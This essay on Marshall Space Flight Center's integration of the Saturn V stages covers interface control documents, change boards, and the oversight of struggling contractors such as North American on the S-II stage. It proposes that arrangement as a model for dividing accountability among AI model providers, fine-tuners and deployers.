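# The Saturn V's integration arrangement as a model for accountability among AI model providers, fine-tuners and deployers

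## Who built the Saturn V, who builds an AI product, and what accountability means

The Saturn V was the three-stage rocket that carried American astronauts to the Moon between 1968 and 1972. NASA bought its stages from three aircraft companies, Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas. The computer maker IBM produced the Instrument Unit, a ring of guidance equipment that sat on top of the third stage. NASA's own rocket centre, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, kept the role of integrator, which meant that it had to make the parts work together and was accountable for the whole vehicle.

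Many AI products also come from several organisations. A model provider trains a base model, a general-purpose AI model that other firms can build on. A fine-tuner trains that model further on its own data to adapt it to a task. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, puts the finished system to use. If the system then hurts somebody, it can be hard to tell which of them should have prevented it, and nobody may have had the job of checking the whole system.

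Nobody appears to have proposed Marshall's arrangement as a template for dividing safety responsibility among these firms. The nearest published use of Apollo in AI governance is about purchasing. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that large buyers can push AI suppliers towards safer products by setting strict conditions of purchase, and it offers Apollo as a case where demanding procurement rules produced reliable machines. The case study is brief, and the rulebook it describes, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, only took effect in 1984, more than a decade after the last Saturn V flew. More importantly, procurement standards settle what a buyer will accept from each supplier, whereas integration is the work of preventing failures that arise when excellent parts are combined, such as a rocket shaking itself to pieces.

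### The parts and their makers

A prime contractor contracts directly with the customer. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, a history of how NASA ran Apollo, lists five principal prime contracts for the Saturn V: one for each of the three stages, one for the Instrument Unit and one for the engines. The dimensions below come from a report on the stage contracts by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress.

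| Part | Prime contractor | Engines | Height | Fuelled weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage (S-IC) | Boeing | five F-1 | 138 ft | 5,022,674 lb |
| Second stage (S-II) | North American Aviation | five J-2 | 81.5 ft | 1,059,171 lb |
| Third stage (S-IVB) | Douglas Aircraft | one J-2 | 58.3 ft | 260,523 lb |
| Instrument Unit | IBM | none | 3 ft | 4,306 lb |
| F-1 and J-2 engines | Rocketdyne, a division of North American | | | |

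Rocketdyne worked for NASA directly, and Marshall managed the engines from a separate Engine Program Office. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* explains that some engines served more than one stage or vehicle, so it made sense to manage them from one place. Boeing therefore built its stage around five engines that NASA had bought from Rocketdyne. If an engine and a stage were incompatible, Marshall held the contracts for both.

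None of these companies, including Boeing, acted as general contractor over the others. Wernher von Braun, who directed Marshall, recalled in *Saturn the Giant*, his chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, that he and his colleagues there had wondered whether to use a single prime contractor or one per stage. Giving everything to one company would have left the rest of the industry unhappy. More important to him, the rocket needed the best engineers and managers available, and several contracts would bring in more of them than one could. Neither reason has much to do with safety or with who answers for a failure. NASA's decision to split the work created the need for a separate integrator, and Marshall filled that role by taking on the systems engineering and overall responsibility for the rocket's development.

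Marshall also developed and built parts of the Saturn V itself. According to von Braun's chapter, Marshall's engineers developed the guidance system and the Instrument Unit in-house before IBM, which had developed the rocket's computer, produced the flight units. They made some of the rocket's first stages too. GAO credits Marshall with building the first two to fly, while von Braun's chapter puts the number assembled there at three.

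Marshall's authority covered only the launch vehicle. Two other NASA centres were responsible for the spacecraft and the launch, and an office in Washington directed all three. The work spread widely below the prime contractors. In his foreword to the standard history, Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980), William Lucas, a later director of Marshall, cites an estimate of 20,000 private firms and 300,000 people.

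### Why a government customer could do the job

Unlike most government customers, Marshall could integrate a Moon rocket, because its staff had been building rockets for longer than almost anyone else. *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974) describes a core group that had stayed together since the 1930s. They had developed the V-2 missile for the German army, moved to Texas after the war to work for the US Army, and settled in Huntsville in 1950. When NASA took the group over in 1960, it acquired more than 4,000 people and $100 million worth of equipment and rocket hardware. The technical staff worked in nine laboratories of several hundred people each and built the first stage of the Saturn I, a smaller forerunner of the Saturn V, in their own shops.

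The Saturn V was too big for this way of working. According to von Braun, 90 percent of Marshall's budget now went to industry, much of it for contracts that covered design and testing as well as manufacture. In September 1963 he split the centre in two. One half funded and supervised the contractors, and the other held the old laboratories, whose engineers became "a sort of architect's staff" who oversaw the soundness of the whole design while contractors built it.

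Von Braun worried that his technical staff would lose their skills if they never built anything themselves, so he insisted that they "keep their hands dirty" on in-house projects that Marshall chose for that purpose. Bilstein explains that engineers who still did this work could judge a contractor's proposal on its merits and would earn the respect of the contractor's own engineers.

A question von Braun asked in 1967 shows why this competence was needed. He was reading a weekly note about tests of the J-2 engine and noticed an inlet pressure. *Managing Saturn* recounts that he wrote in the margin to ask whether the figure would allow the pressure in the second stage's hydrogen tank, which a different contractor made, to be lowered by 2 pounds per square inch, and what the second-stage people were doing about it. The question mattered even if neither contractor was at fault, and asking it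 required someone who knew enough about both the engine and the tank.

Competence of this kind took money and time, and not everyone at NASA thought it was worthwhile. *The Program Management Concept* includes an anecdote about Marshall's engineers taking apart the second stages that North American delivered and examining every piece, which nearly stopped production. James Webb, NASA's administrator, told von Braun to stop and trust American industry. At the meeting that followed, one of the engineers showed Webb a rag and said it was the sort of thing they found inside. The compromise became known as the 10 percent rule: NASA would spend a tenth of all its funding on keeping expertise in-house, and would use that expertise to check its contractors. An AI firm that wanted to copy Marshall would need a similar budget for in-house expertise as well as a similar organisational structure.

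### One AI product, three organisations

In a hypothetical example, a hospital emergency room uses an AI assistant for triage, which means sorting arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Firm A trains a base model on a vast range of text. Firm B licenses the model and fine-tunes it on medical records to suggest a level of urgency from a patient's symptoms and vital signs. The hospital buys the fine-tuned model from firm B and deploys it at the front desk, where a nurse reads the suggestion and decides who is seen first.

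The contracts differ from NASA's. Marshall had a direct agreement with every major supplier and an equal right to enter Boeing's plant or Rocketdyne's. The hospital has an agreement with firm B but may never have communicated with firm A.

The firms may also know much less about each other's work. Boeing knew precisely what its stage was for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this also tended to be true of older AI systems, which were built for a single task. The developer and the deployer often worked together, and both could foresee most of the harms. By contrast, a fine-tuner can adapt a general-purpose model without knowing how its provider made it. The provider may not know that anybody has adapted the model, or for what, so Firm A might not know that its model is ranking people with chest pain.

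Three organisations is also a simplification. Firm A probably rents computing power from a cloud company and pays a data supplier for examples labelled by human workers. Firm B may buy its testing tools. The firms whose models, data, tools and services go into a system make up its AI supply chain, though it is more like a network than a chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, ran automated searches through more than 13,000 public documents, and recorded who supplied, funded or worked with whom. They found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after they dropped those that seldom appeared. The real network is denser, because public documents leave out private deals. One organisation can also hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and deploys its own chatbot.

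The Saturn programme involved an estimated 20,000 firms, all working directly or indirectly on a rocket for one customer. The organisations in the AI map make thousands of different products and have no central customer. This difference, rather than the number of organisations, distinguishes the two cases.

### Three questions inside one word

Suppose a woman arrives at the hospital with nausea and an aching back. She is having a heart attack, but the assistant rates her as low urgency, the nurse accepts the rating, and the patient waits for hours. Asking who was responsible combines at least three questions, which can have different answers.

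One question is about tasks. Somebody should have tested the assistant on heart attacks with unusual symptoms, and it matters who had that duty before anything went wrong. Another is about accountability, the duty to explain and correct what one was responsible for and to bear the consequences. Someone has to find out why the rating was wrong, fix it, and face the family or a regulator. The last is about liability, meaning who has the legal duty to pay compensation for harm.

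The Saturn V programme divided these responsibilities quite clearly. The contractors built and tested the stages, and Marshall answered for the rocket. Taxpayers paid most of the bill because the initial contracts for the stages were cost-plus-fixed-fee. GAO explains that under these contracts the government reimbursed a contractor's actual costs and paid a predetermined fee on top. NASA later converted the first- and third-stage contracts so that the fee depended on how well the contractor met its targets, but the second-stage contract kept its fixed fee. A contractor that had to redo bad work could therefore expect to recover most of the expense, which probably made it easier to admit to problems. Firm A, firm B and the hospital lack this protection, so each has a financial reason to locate the fault elsewhere.

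Courts can also settle who pays while leaving the other two questions open. In American product liability, as Wang and colleagues describe it, every party in the chain of commerce can be liable to an injured person, and the court lets those parties sort out among themselves who ultimately pays. This helps the patient, but it does not establish who should have run the missing test or who will run it next time.

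### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands" in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson was dissatisfied with blaming whoever sits at the top, which can punish a person who had little to do with the decision, and with blaming the whole organisation, which lets every individual inside it off. He argued for looking at what each person did and knew, and for treating their excuses with some suspicion.

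The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write software in pieces and companies build on one another's code, so when a system injures someone, there may be no single person whose decision explains it. She counted this as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software firms' practice of claiming ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from liability, because compensating a victim is different from answering for what happened.

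All of this applies to the woman with the aching back. Firm A can say that it never offered its model for triage, Firm B can show good test results from the records it had, and the hospital can say that it relied on those results. All three statements may be true even though the patient had to wait.

Marshall's arrangement is one answer to the problem, because it makes a single body accountable for the whole. This looks like the hierarchical solution that Thompson distrusted, and his criticism would apply to an integrator that had the title but not the knowledge, since it would only add another party to those already involved. Marshall's case is stronger because its engineers knew the parts and could fairly be held accountable for how those parts fitted together.

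Fine-tuning creates a further difficulty that rocket engineers did not face in this form, because it alters the base model itself. A Boeing stage was still recognisable after workers had stacked another one on top of it. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can cleanly separate a fine-tuned model into parts to see which firm is responsible for which behaviour. They contrast this with an existing rule that makes a component supplier liable only if its component was defective, if integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. That rule works only if a court can tell the component from the product. With a fine-tuned model, the court would have to reconstruct what each firm changed and connect those changes to the harm, which is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that model providers should escape responsibility, because those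 firms keep access to the core components, control what they release, and are few enough that everyone downstream depends on their choices.

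## How Marshall controlled the interfaces between stages

Marshall could be accountable for how the parts fitted together only if someone had written down what a good fit was. An interface is the boundary where two parts meet, along with everything that crosses it. Between the second and third stages, that meant the loads in the metal, the signals in the cables and the order in which technicians connected them. Marshall recorded these terms in interface control documents, which both sides had to agree to and neither could change alone.

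Bowden (1967), in *Saturn V interface management*, wrote that the system was meant to keep designs compatible when different organisations were responsible for them. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, NASA's human spaceflight centres agreed in February 1963 to store their interface documents together. Over the next several years they put hundreds of these documents in a repository in Huntsville.

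### What an interface control document contained

Bilstein sorts the problems at these boundaries into physical, functional and procedural ones, and adds that they often became intertwined. NASA's *Apollo Inter-Center ICD Management Procedure* (1969), which governed the documents shared between NASA centres, has a fourth category for environmental effects:

- Physical terms cover form and fit, including the clearance that stops one part from hitting another and lets a technician reach it.
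- Functional terms cover structural loads, fluid flows and the characteristics of electrical signals.
- Environmental terms cover the effects of one part on another through shock, vibration, heat or electromagnetic interference.
- Procedural terms cover the sequence of events in assembly, servicing, testing and operation.

The procedure also lists requirements to leave out of a document, namely those that change too often to be worth controlling, concern only one centre, or already appear in a test specification. A stage contractor could therefore redesign much of its stage without asking its neighbours, as long as nothing changed at the boundary.

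Marshall Space Flight Center's *Interface Control Document Definition of Saturn SA-507 Flight Sequence Program* (1967) covers timing and signals for SA-507, the Saturn V that launched Apollo 12 in November 1969. The computer in IBM's Instrument Unit issued commands to the whole rocket. Each stage had a switch selector, a device that received a coded command and activated one of 112 circuits. The document defines the events of the flight, the channel assignments for the switch selectors, and the time bases, which are clocks that start at a particular event, such as lift-off, and that the computer uses to time the events that follow. The rest of the document covers the on/off signals and interrupts that passed between the computer and the other equipment.

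An error in the list of channels could have been serious. If North American had wired a channel to one valve while IBM's programmers believed it operated another, the stage could have passed its tests at North American's plant and the computer could have passed IBM's. The mistake would have appeared only when somebody connected the two.

The document's requirements applied to Marshall, the integrator, as well as to its contractors. The document also took precedence over more convenient descriptions of the rocket. In the flight manual for SA-507, NASA (1969) stated that the manual was for information only and that in any conflict "the control document will rule".

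### Following one change

In an invented example, North American finds during a vibration test that an electrical connector at the top of the second stage can work loose. The connector joins the second stage's cables to those in Douglas's third stage and carries commands from the computer. North American wants to replace it with a slightly longer one that has a stronger locking ring.

Its engineers write an engineering change proposal, which describes how the new design would differ from the approved one. They then compare it with the existing interface documents. Bilstein explains that because Marshall had these documents drawn up early, a contractor knew in advance what else a change would affect and could warn the people concerned. Here the pins and signals stay the same, but the extra length may take up space that Douglas needs for its cables. The locking ring may also need a new tool,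 which matters to the technicians who stack the stages at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

Marshall's policy was to approve mandatory changes only. A connector that was merely lighter or cheaper might have failed at this point, whereas one that fixes a loose connection has a good case. The proposal then goes to a change board, a group with authority to approve or refuse it. Which board depends on how far the effects reach:

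| What the change affects | Where the decision is made | The connector example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stage only | Marshall's project-level change board | The connector joins two cables inside the second stage |
| Another contractor's part | The programme level, using Level B documents | The connector joins North American's cables to Douglas's |
| Another NASA centre | An inter-center panel, using Level A documents | Kennedy's technicians need a new tool |

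Since the connector mates with Douglas's half, North American cannot settle the matter with the Marshall office that manages the second stage. The proposal goes up to Arthur Rudolph's Saturn V Program Office, which was in charge of all the stages. NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, from the inquiry into the launch-pad fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967, describes the formal arrangement. Rudolph's office provided the chairman of the programme-level board, and the half of Marshall that managed contractors had final authority over the launch vehicle's configuration. If Douglas objected to the longer connector, the argument would therefore reach people who managed both companies' contracts. However, the review board described the organisation on paper and did not try to establish how these offices worked together in practice.

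The new tool involves Kennedy, so the change goes to an Inter-Center Coordination Panel of technical staff from the centres affected. By 1967 there were eight such panels and 24 sub-panels. If the panel agrees to the change, it prepares an interface revision notice recording the amendment to the control document. Each centre's programme office then assesses the effects before the centre's change board decides. According to Apollo Explorer, Kennedy's boards did this by circulating a "request for impact" through the centre, which asked whether the proposal would harm any of its work, what the modifications would cost and when the operations and maintenance groups needed them.

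NASA's 1969 procedure gave the programme office fifteen working days to get a decision. A board could delay, but it had to notify the other centres in writing. It could not alter the technical text, and if a document needed more work, the board had to return it to the panel with instructions. Each centre that approved the change issued a numbered directive, and the numbers went on the document so that a later reader could see which centres had agreed. To stop amendments from piling up, the procedure allowed a document no more than six outstanding approved revision notices before somebody had to produce a new edition.

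If the panel could not agree, the dispute went to the Panel Review Board, which the Apollo Program Director in Washington chaired. Under the 1969 procedure, disagreements between the centres' change boards went to a "Level I" board at headquarters. (The boards' numbered levels are separate from the documents' lettered levels.) The Apollo Program Director signed that board's directives, so both routes led to the same official.

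After a change was approved, someone had to send the new details to everyone affected and make sure they followed them. Marshall wanted to know the exact configuration of each vehicle arriving at the launch site. It also wanted to be able to trace a failure in a part or material to its origin, which it called traceability. If the new connector later broke, investigators would want to know where it had come from as well as which drawing it matched.

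### What happened in a working group

Much of the argument about interfaces took place in working groups below the change boards. Oswald Lange, then head of Marshall's Saturn office, created the groups in 1960 to bring together engineers from Marshall and the contractors. A senior engineer from one of Marshall's laboratories chaired each group. The groups could investigate a problem and recommend a solution, but the recommendation had to go through a change board.

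*Minutes of Vehicle Mechanical Design Integration Working Group Meeting* (Griner, 1964) records two days of discussion at Douglas's plant in Huntington Beach, California, about the third stage. Douglas had prepared a 219-page document for the meeting. The agenda included the positions of connector brackets and the routing of cables between the second and third stages, so the invented change above resembles the group's ordinary work.

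The meeting began with overdue tasks. Each task had a number, a responsible office and a due date. One of Marshall's engineers pointed out that Douglas had been closing tasks in its monthly report by stating that a reply would be sent. But a task stayed open until the group's chairman or secretary had accepted the documents that completed it, so the party doing the work could not declare it finished.

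The discussion also turned up problems that the paperwork had missed. A Marshall engineer reported that, according to his division's analysis, joints on the third stage would not be strong enough in tension. Douglas had not received the memorandum with the loads used in this analysis and had been working from different ones. Someone then pointed out that Marshall's loads were out of date too, because the payload had since become heavier.

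A disagreement about a propellant duct is more troubling. One of Marshall's engineers presented charts showing a hazardous condition where the duct met the engine. Douglas asked where he got his manufacturing tolerances, and he said some came from a supplier's catalogue because he could not get them from Douglas. Douglas said its tests showed that the seal was acceptable and that it did not consider the condition a problem. A senior member of the laboratories then said that the laboratories had made their recommendations to Marshall's contract managers and had warned Douglas, so they had nothing further to do.

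The minutes record who gave the warning and who received it, which would have helped an inquiry. But the engineers who believed there was a hazard treated passing on the warning as the end of their task. Someone in the contract-management half of Marshall still had to decide whether Douglas or the laboratory was right.

That division of authority caused friction elsewhere. Marshall was the sole integrator, but its own staff disagreed about who was in charge. In 1964 von Braun and his deputy, Eberhard Rees, told headquarters that the stage manager was the contractor's only contact and that the laboratories carefully avoided interfering with the contract. Bilstein reports that a senior manager in the Saturn V office wrote in the margin of the minutes, "Wouldn't it be good if this were so!" Von Braun took several months to issue a detailed directive asserting the programme office's authority.

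### Reviews and Rudolph's names

Rudolph worried that people on a large programme would "go off on tangents". He made each of his offices write a plan of what it would do and how, which his staff often resented. Bilstein says most came to accept this because writing the plans forced them to think about how their work affected other offices, even if they seldom looked at the documents again.

He also gave the managers of functions such as testing and systems engineering as much authority as the stage managers. Other programme offices at Marshall tended to favour hardware managers. Rudolph's office thought stage managers could be parochial, so it wanted people of equal standing whose work covered every stage. A test manager, for example, had reason to care about the interface between two stages even if both stage managers were satisfied with their own side.

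From late 1964, senior managers from Marshall and each contractor held quarterly reviews, in addition to the daily contact through Marshall's resident offices in the contractors' plants. From early 1965, Rudolph also held a monthly review with all his project offices. He preferred a few thorough meetings to many short ones, and his staff joked about how late they ran. Technical reviews covered each stage's design and, before launch, its readiness to fly.

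The monthly reviews could use the Program Control Center, a conference room in Huntsville lined with charts of cost, schedule and technical problems. Rudolph insisted that every chart carry the name of the person responsible for its information. If nobody in the room could answer a question, someone could phone to get that person, or the answer, during the meeting. Charts of unresolved problems also identified an "Action Manager", who had to deal with the problem. Notebooks behind the charts listed the people responsible for each system at Marshall, the other centres and the contractors. When a valve failed, Rudolph's staff could phone the people who knew about that valve without waiting for an office to decide who should reply.

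This is a practical response to the problem of many hands. Thousands of people might have contributed to a faulty valve. The person named on a chart had to be able to explain what was happening or get it fixed, but was not necessarily to blame. Rudolph could identify that person before anybody knew the cause, whereas deciding who was at fault would usually require an investigation.

### Backlogs, costs and bad information

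These procedures produced so much paper that Marshall's programme office found it was becoming unmanageable and that people could not tell which instructions took precedence. The office spent several weeks working out an order of authority, then drew the key documents on a master chart and handed out copies small enough for a notebook.

Kennedy had a harder time. Headquarters issued its manual on controlling changes in May 1964, when work at the launch site was already under way, and Kennedy did not announce plans to implement it until September 1965. By 1968 NASA officials were very concerned about a backlog of "open" interface documents, which the centres had not yet approved. An open document meant the two sides of an interface might still be incompatible.

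NASA had by then also hired Boeing to help with integration, and in May 1968 a Boeing investigation found two weaknesses in Kennedy's programme. Apollo Explorer reports that extraneous material in the documents made coordination between the centres difficult, and that the complicated way of processing them wasted time. Kennedy overhauled its procedures over the next six months and closed all the documents before the first crewed Apollo flight in October. The procedure NASA issued the following January addresses both weaknesses by listing what to leave out and setting a fifteen-day limit, although it replaced a 1966 version that may already have had similar rules.

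The backlog shows a drawback of requiring everyone's agreement. Each extra detail in a document gave the parties more to negotiate, and an unfinished agreement protected nobody. The deadline of a crewed launch probably helped Kennedy to finish. A product that its makers can release at any time and update afterwards has no comparable deadline for settling every open question.

These controls were also expensive. Marshall's managers learned to ask whether they were demanding too much information from contractors and whether anybody was using it. Rees thought that controlling changes had been extremely fruitful for Apollo, given the programme's large budget and the consequences of failure, but warned that the same effort on a project with less money "could have been prohibitively expensive".

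PERT, the programme's computerised scheduling network, shows that managers could have a great deal of information and still be badly informed. Staff at contractors' plants recorded the progress of nearly every item of hardware, and the network condensed 90,000 events into 800 main entries. It was meant to show, for example, how a faulty exhaust line on a test stand in California would affect a launch date in Florida. In 1964 von Braun called it the best source available on the status of the hardware. Yet it did not reveal a problem with parts on one of Boeing's test stages, and NASA phased it out around the time of the first Saturn V launch in November 1967.

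Bilstein does not connect the decision to that one mistake. The network was extremely expensive and took many people to run. Richard Smith, who later held Rudolph's job, said that it usually lagged behind events, was hard to analyse at that level of detail, and could be manipulated by people who wanted to hide real problems. Even so, managers interviewed in 1973 remembered it as one of their most useful systems.

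Smith's point about manipulation suggests why interface documents may have been more dependable than the schedule network. The network relied on contractors to report their own progress, and a contractor that was falling behind had a reason to make its figures look better. An interface document needed the agreement of the party on the other side of the interface, which any mistake would also affect. Douglas, for example, had reason to object if North American's connector took up its space. That incentive existed only where two parties shared a boundary, though, and a defect deep inside one stage might not affect anyone else until it caused a failure.

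### What the system left to contracts and courts

Marshall's system assigned tasks and named the people who had to explain problems, but it did not determine who owed compensation for harm. NASA required interface documents to contain design criteria, technical details and operating procedures. When the change boards considered money, they considered the cost of making a change. If the invented connector had failed and injured a technician at Kennedy, the records could have shown who approved it and who had to find out what went wrong. Contracts and the law would have determined who owed the technician damages.

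## The S-II stage: what the integrator did when a supplier was failing

A contractor could honour every interface document and still fail to build a sound stage on time. North American Aviation nearly did so with the S-II, the Saturn V's second stage. Its stages ran late and over budget, and two of its test stages broke apart. Nobody else was building the S-II, so Marshall had to find a way to make North American succeed.

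### A stage with little margin

According to NASA's official history, *Stages to Saturn*, the S-II's tank structure made up only about 3 percent of its fuelled weight, so the walls were extremely thin. A single insulated wall, called a common bulkhead, separated the oxygen and hydrogen tanks and saved about four tonnes. Marshall's engineers doubted that North American could make one so large and insisted on more conventional designs as a backup.

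Welding was the hardest part. Workers at the factory in Seal Beach, California, had to join more than half a mile of seams in an aluminium alloy that welders generally avoided. North American had chosen the alloy because it was stronger in extreme cold. A single weld around the tank ran more than 100 feet. On one of the first attempts, a crew had finished 80 percent of the circle when heat made the rest balloon out of shape. The company did not manage an error-free weld between the hydrogen tank's dome and its wall until January 1968, when it had only about six stages left to build.

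The hydrogen tank also needed insulation. North American glued foam-filled panels to the outside, but air trapped behind them could turn into liquid oxygen and weaken the bond. The company ran helium through grooves in the panels to keep the air out. Pieces still fell off, and the company eventually sprayed foam directly onto the tank. In June 1964 a Marshall memorandum noted that North American had not fully qualified the panels, meaning tests had not yet shown they were fit for flight. Marshall's staff had discovered this, and it shocked managers at both Marshall and North American.

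Marshall then made the work harder by requiring a lighter S-II. The Apollo spacecraft kept getting heavier, so the rocket had to get lighter. Engineers could gain a pound of payload by removing one pound from the third stage, four or five from the second, or 14 from the first. Douglas already had the third stage in production, and removing enough weight from the first would have taken too much time and effort, so the weight had to come out of the second stage, the S-II. The decision made sense for the rocket as a whole, and it took an integrator to make it, but it added to the difficulties of a supplier that was already struggling.

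In October 1964 the bottom of a tank ruptured during a test, at less than the pressure it was supposed to withstand. Investigators traced the failure to a repair weld done by hand. The following spring NASA tried to recover lost time by cancelling the S-II intended for vibration tests and using the one intended for structural tests for both. This saved $17 million and eased the load on the factory, but losing that stage would now disrupt both sets of tests.

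### The first loss and the Phillips review

On 29 September 1965, engineers at Seal Beach loaded this test stage to simulate the forces at the end of the first stage's burn. It broke apart at 144 percent of the limit load, the greatest load expected in service, so the result did not mean that an S-II would have failed in flight. But NASA had lost the stage it needed for vibration tests in Huntsville.

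Two weeks later North American's president, J. L. Atwood, visited von Braun. General Edmund O'Connor, who ran the half of Marshall that managed contractors, had told von Braun that the programme was "out of control". Von Braun got Atwood to promise a new S-II manager and a senior executive to monitor the delays. O'Connor also wrote to Harrison Storms, the head of the company's Space and Information Systems Division, which built the stage. He severely criticised the division's management but acknowledged that the breakdown reflected poorly on Marshall's too.

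General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme from Washington, wanted a broader investigation. From 22 November to 6 December he led a team that examined the S-II and the Apollo spacecraft, which the same division was building. O'Connor and Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, took part. On 19 December Phillips (1965), in *Phillips Report*, told Atwood that he was "definitely not satisfied" with either programme. The findings on the S-II included the following:

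- North American had rescheduled delivery of a test version of the common bulkhead five times, for a total delay of more than a year.
- It had also rescheduled the first firing of a stage with all its systems five times, again by more than a year.
- Delivery of the first two flight stages had slipped by more than a year.
- The company's estimate of the cost of ten stages had more than tripled, even though the programme now included less hardware.

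In 1961, when Marshall invited bids, one of its procurement officers told companies that the important thing NASA was buying was "the efficient management of a stage system". Phillips's team thought North American had failed to provide it. Each programme manager directly controlled less than half of the manpower on his programme. Other departments set their own tasks, schedules and budgets, which did not necessarily match, and when work fell behind, people changed the plan to fit. The programme managers did not control the interfaces between these departments, so North American had the same problem inside one division that Marshall's interface documents addressed between companies.

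George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, sent Atwood his own letter on the same day. He wrote that the S-II-T, a stage for test firings in Mississippi, had left the factory with about 21,000 hours of work left to do. The figure had since risen above 50,000. Mueller found it hard to understand how such an experienced company could spend more than half a billion dollars over four and a half years without firing a stage with flight systems.

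Phillips's team suggested ways to reorganise Storms's division but said these were "not considered directive in nature". They wrote that solving North American's internal problems was "both a prerogative and a responsibility" of its own management. They also held that Atwood's head office remained accountable to NASA for results, even though it had delegated the work to the division. If NASA had ordered a particular reorganisation and it had failed, North American could have blamed NASA.

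The advice still came with considerable pressure. Phillips asked for Atwood's plans by the end of January and recommended that the same team return in March. Mueller urged Atwood to move out senior people who were not contributing. In January 1966 Robert Greer, a retired Air Force general who had recently joined the company, took over the S-II programme, and his predecessor stayed on as his deputy. Greer held a 45-minute meeting every morning and invited planners and assembly-line engineers as well as senior managers, so that people could raise problems directly with those who could solve them.

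Nobody seems to have told James Webb, NASA's administrator, about Phillips's report until after the launch-pad fire of January 1967. An integrator can investigate a supplier thoroughly and still fail to inform its own leader.

### The burst tank in Mississippi

Rees was more worried than most of his colleagues. In a memorandum to von Braun on 9 December 1965, copied to Phillips, he warned that an explosion could destroy the S-II-T and badly damage NASA's only stand for testing it. He also suggested that NASA consider giving later stages to another company. The government owned most of the S-II production facilities and could have handed them over, but Rees accepted that the change would cause serious disruption. He found it "unbearable" to depend on a failing contractor that had the government "tightly over a barrel". Marshall could press North American to change its managers much more easily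 than it could replace the company.

In April 1966 one of Phillips's representatives reported that the experienced test crew in Mississippi had gone home to California and left inexperienced people in charge. Two fires cut short a test on 25 May. While investigating the cause, technicians pumped helium into the empty hydrogen tank to check the pressure, and the tank burst. NASA's history dates the burst to Saturday 28 May. Bilstein's earlier management study gives 27 May, but NASA's history is more detailed and correctly places that Saturday in the Memorial Day weekend.

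William Allen had arrived in April to manage North American's operation there. In an interview (Bilstein and Allen), he traced the accident to a change of shift. A technician had disconnected the line that sensed the tank's pressure, and the next shift was supposed to reconnect it. The test conductor began to raise the pressure before they had done so, and his gauge did not move. The stage's automatic valves were releasing the excess gas, as they should have, but a technician who assumed that somebody had left a valve open closed it, and the gas could no longer escape. Allen remembered no injuries, though NASA's history lists five injured men and two more hospitalized for observation.

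The mistake occurred between two shifts of the same company, a boundary that Marshall's interface documents did not cover. Von Braun saw nothing basically wrong with the stage's design and blamed North American's management, procedures and human error. But the investigation also found tiny cracks in the tank near the rupture, and inspectors then found more in other stages. In May 1967 NASA removed the second stage from the first complete Saturn V to examine it and found a dozen imperfections.

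Allen responded to the accident by changing how his crews qualified for their work. A new technician was at first allowed only to watch, then to carry out instructions, and later to do the whole job while an instructor observed. A board of senior managers, chaired by Allen, assessed each person. According to Allen, NASA officials had previously told North American to learn from Boeing, but by late 1966 they were telling Boeing to learn from North American. He was describing his own success, but the reform fits what Phillips had asked for, since the company devised it and remained responsible for whether it worked.

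### Inside the contractors' plants

Marshall supervised its contractors closely and continuously inside their plants, without waiting for a crisis. It called this practice contractor penetration and extended it to the contractors' dealings with their own suppliers. *Management Philosophies as Applied to Major NASA Programs* (Dannenberg, 1974) reports that Rees thought managers should ask probing questions to find an organisation's weakest links.

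Staff in the resident managers' offices did this work from day to day. Bilstein explains that each resident manager had a small staff of engineers and contract specialists and was in daily contact with the project manager in Huntsville. He could make some decisions on the spot, including ones that committed Marshall. Rees valued him as a check on everybody else's priorities, because engineers tended to pursue perfection at the expense of cost and schedule, while a contractor might put schedule and profit first.

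When a plant was in serious trouble, Marshall sent in groups called Tiger Teams. It also set up a joint group on the S-II's welding in late 1966, under Werner Kuers of Marshall and Ralph Ruud of North American. They cut the humidity in the welding area from 50–60 percent to 30 percent and hung canvas curtains to create a clean room. North American had been moving the welding tool around the tank. The group recommended keeping the tool still and rotating the tank on a motorised table, a method Marshall had tested and already used on the first stage. An integrator with access to every plant could pass on a solution that one contractor might have had little reason to share with another.

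Marshall was more forceful with Douglas, which built the third stage. Douglas tested its stages at Sacramento, a site that belonged to the company's engineering and manufacturing divisions and had ties to two other plants. Nobody there had the authority to coordinate a test. Lee James, a senior Saturn manager at Marshall, told a review in 1964, "We forced Douglas to reorganize Sacramento into a separate entity." The site then reported directly to senior management, and Marshall had a say in who ran it. Marshall also appointed a stronger resident manager from more than 90 applicants.

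James recognised that Marshall could confuse a contractor too. Douglas's stage flew on both the Saturn IB and the Saturn V, so two Marshall offices might have given the company conflicting instructions. Marshall made the Saturn IB's stage manager a deputy to his Saturn V counterpart, which gave Douglas one office to answer to. Bilstein reports that most of the pressure on contractors came early, and that Douglas took on more responsibility once its production was running well.

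### Who paid

NASA's original contracts for the stages paid a fixed fee on top of costs. A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract also reimburses costs, but the two sides agree on a target cost and target fee. The fee rises if the work costs less than the target and falls if it costs more. NASA could also link the fee to schedule and performance.

In an invented example, both contracts start with an expected cost of $100 million and a fee of $6 million. Under the incentive contract, the fee changes by 20 cents for every dollar the actual cost is above or below $100 million.

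| Actual cost | Fixed fee | Government pays | Incentive fee | Government pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90 million | $6 million | $96 million | $8 million | $98 million |
| $100 million | $6 million | $106 million | $6 million | $106 million |
| $120 million | $6 million | $126 million | $2 million | $122 million |

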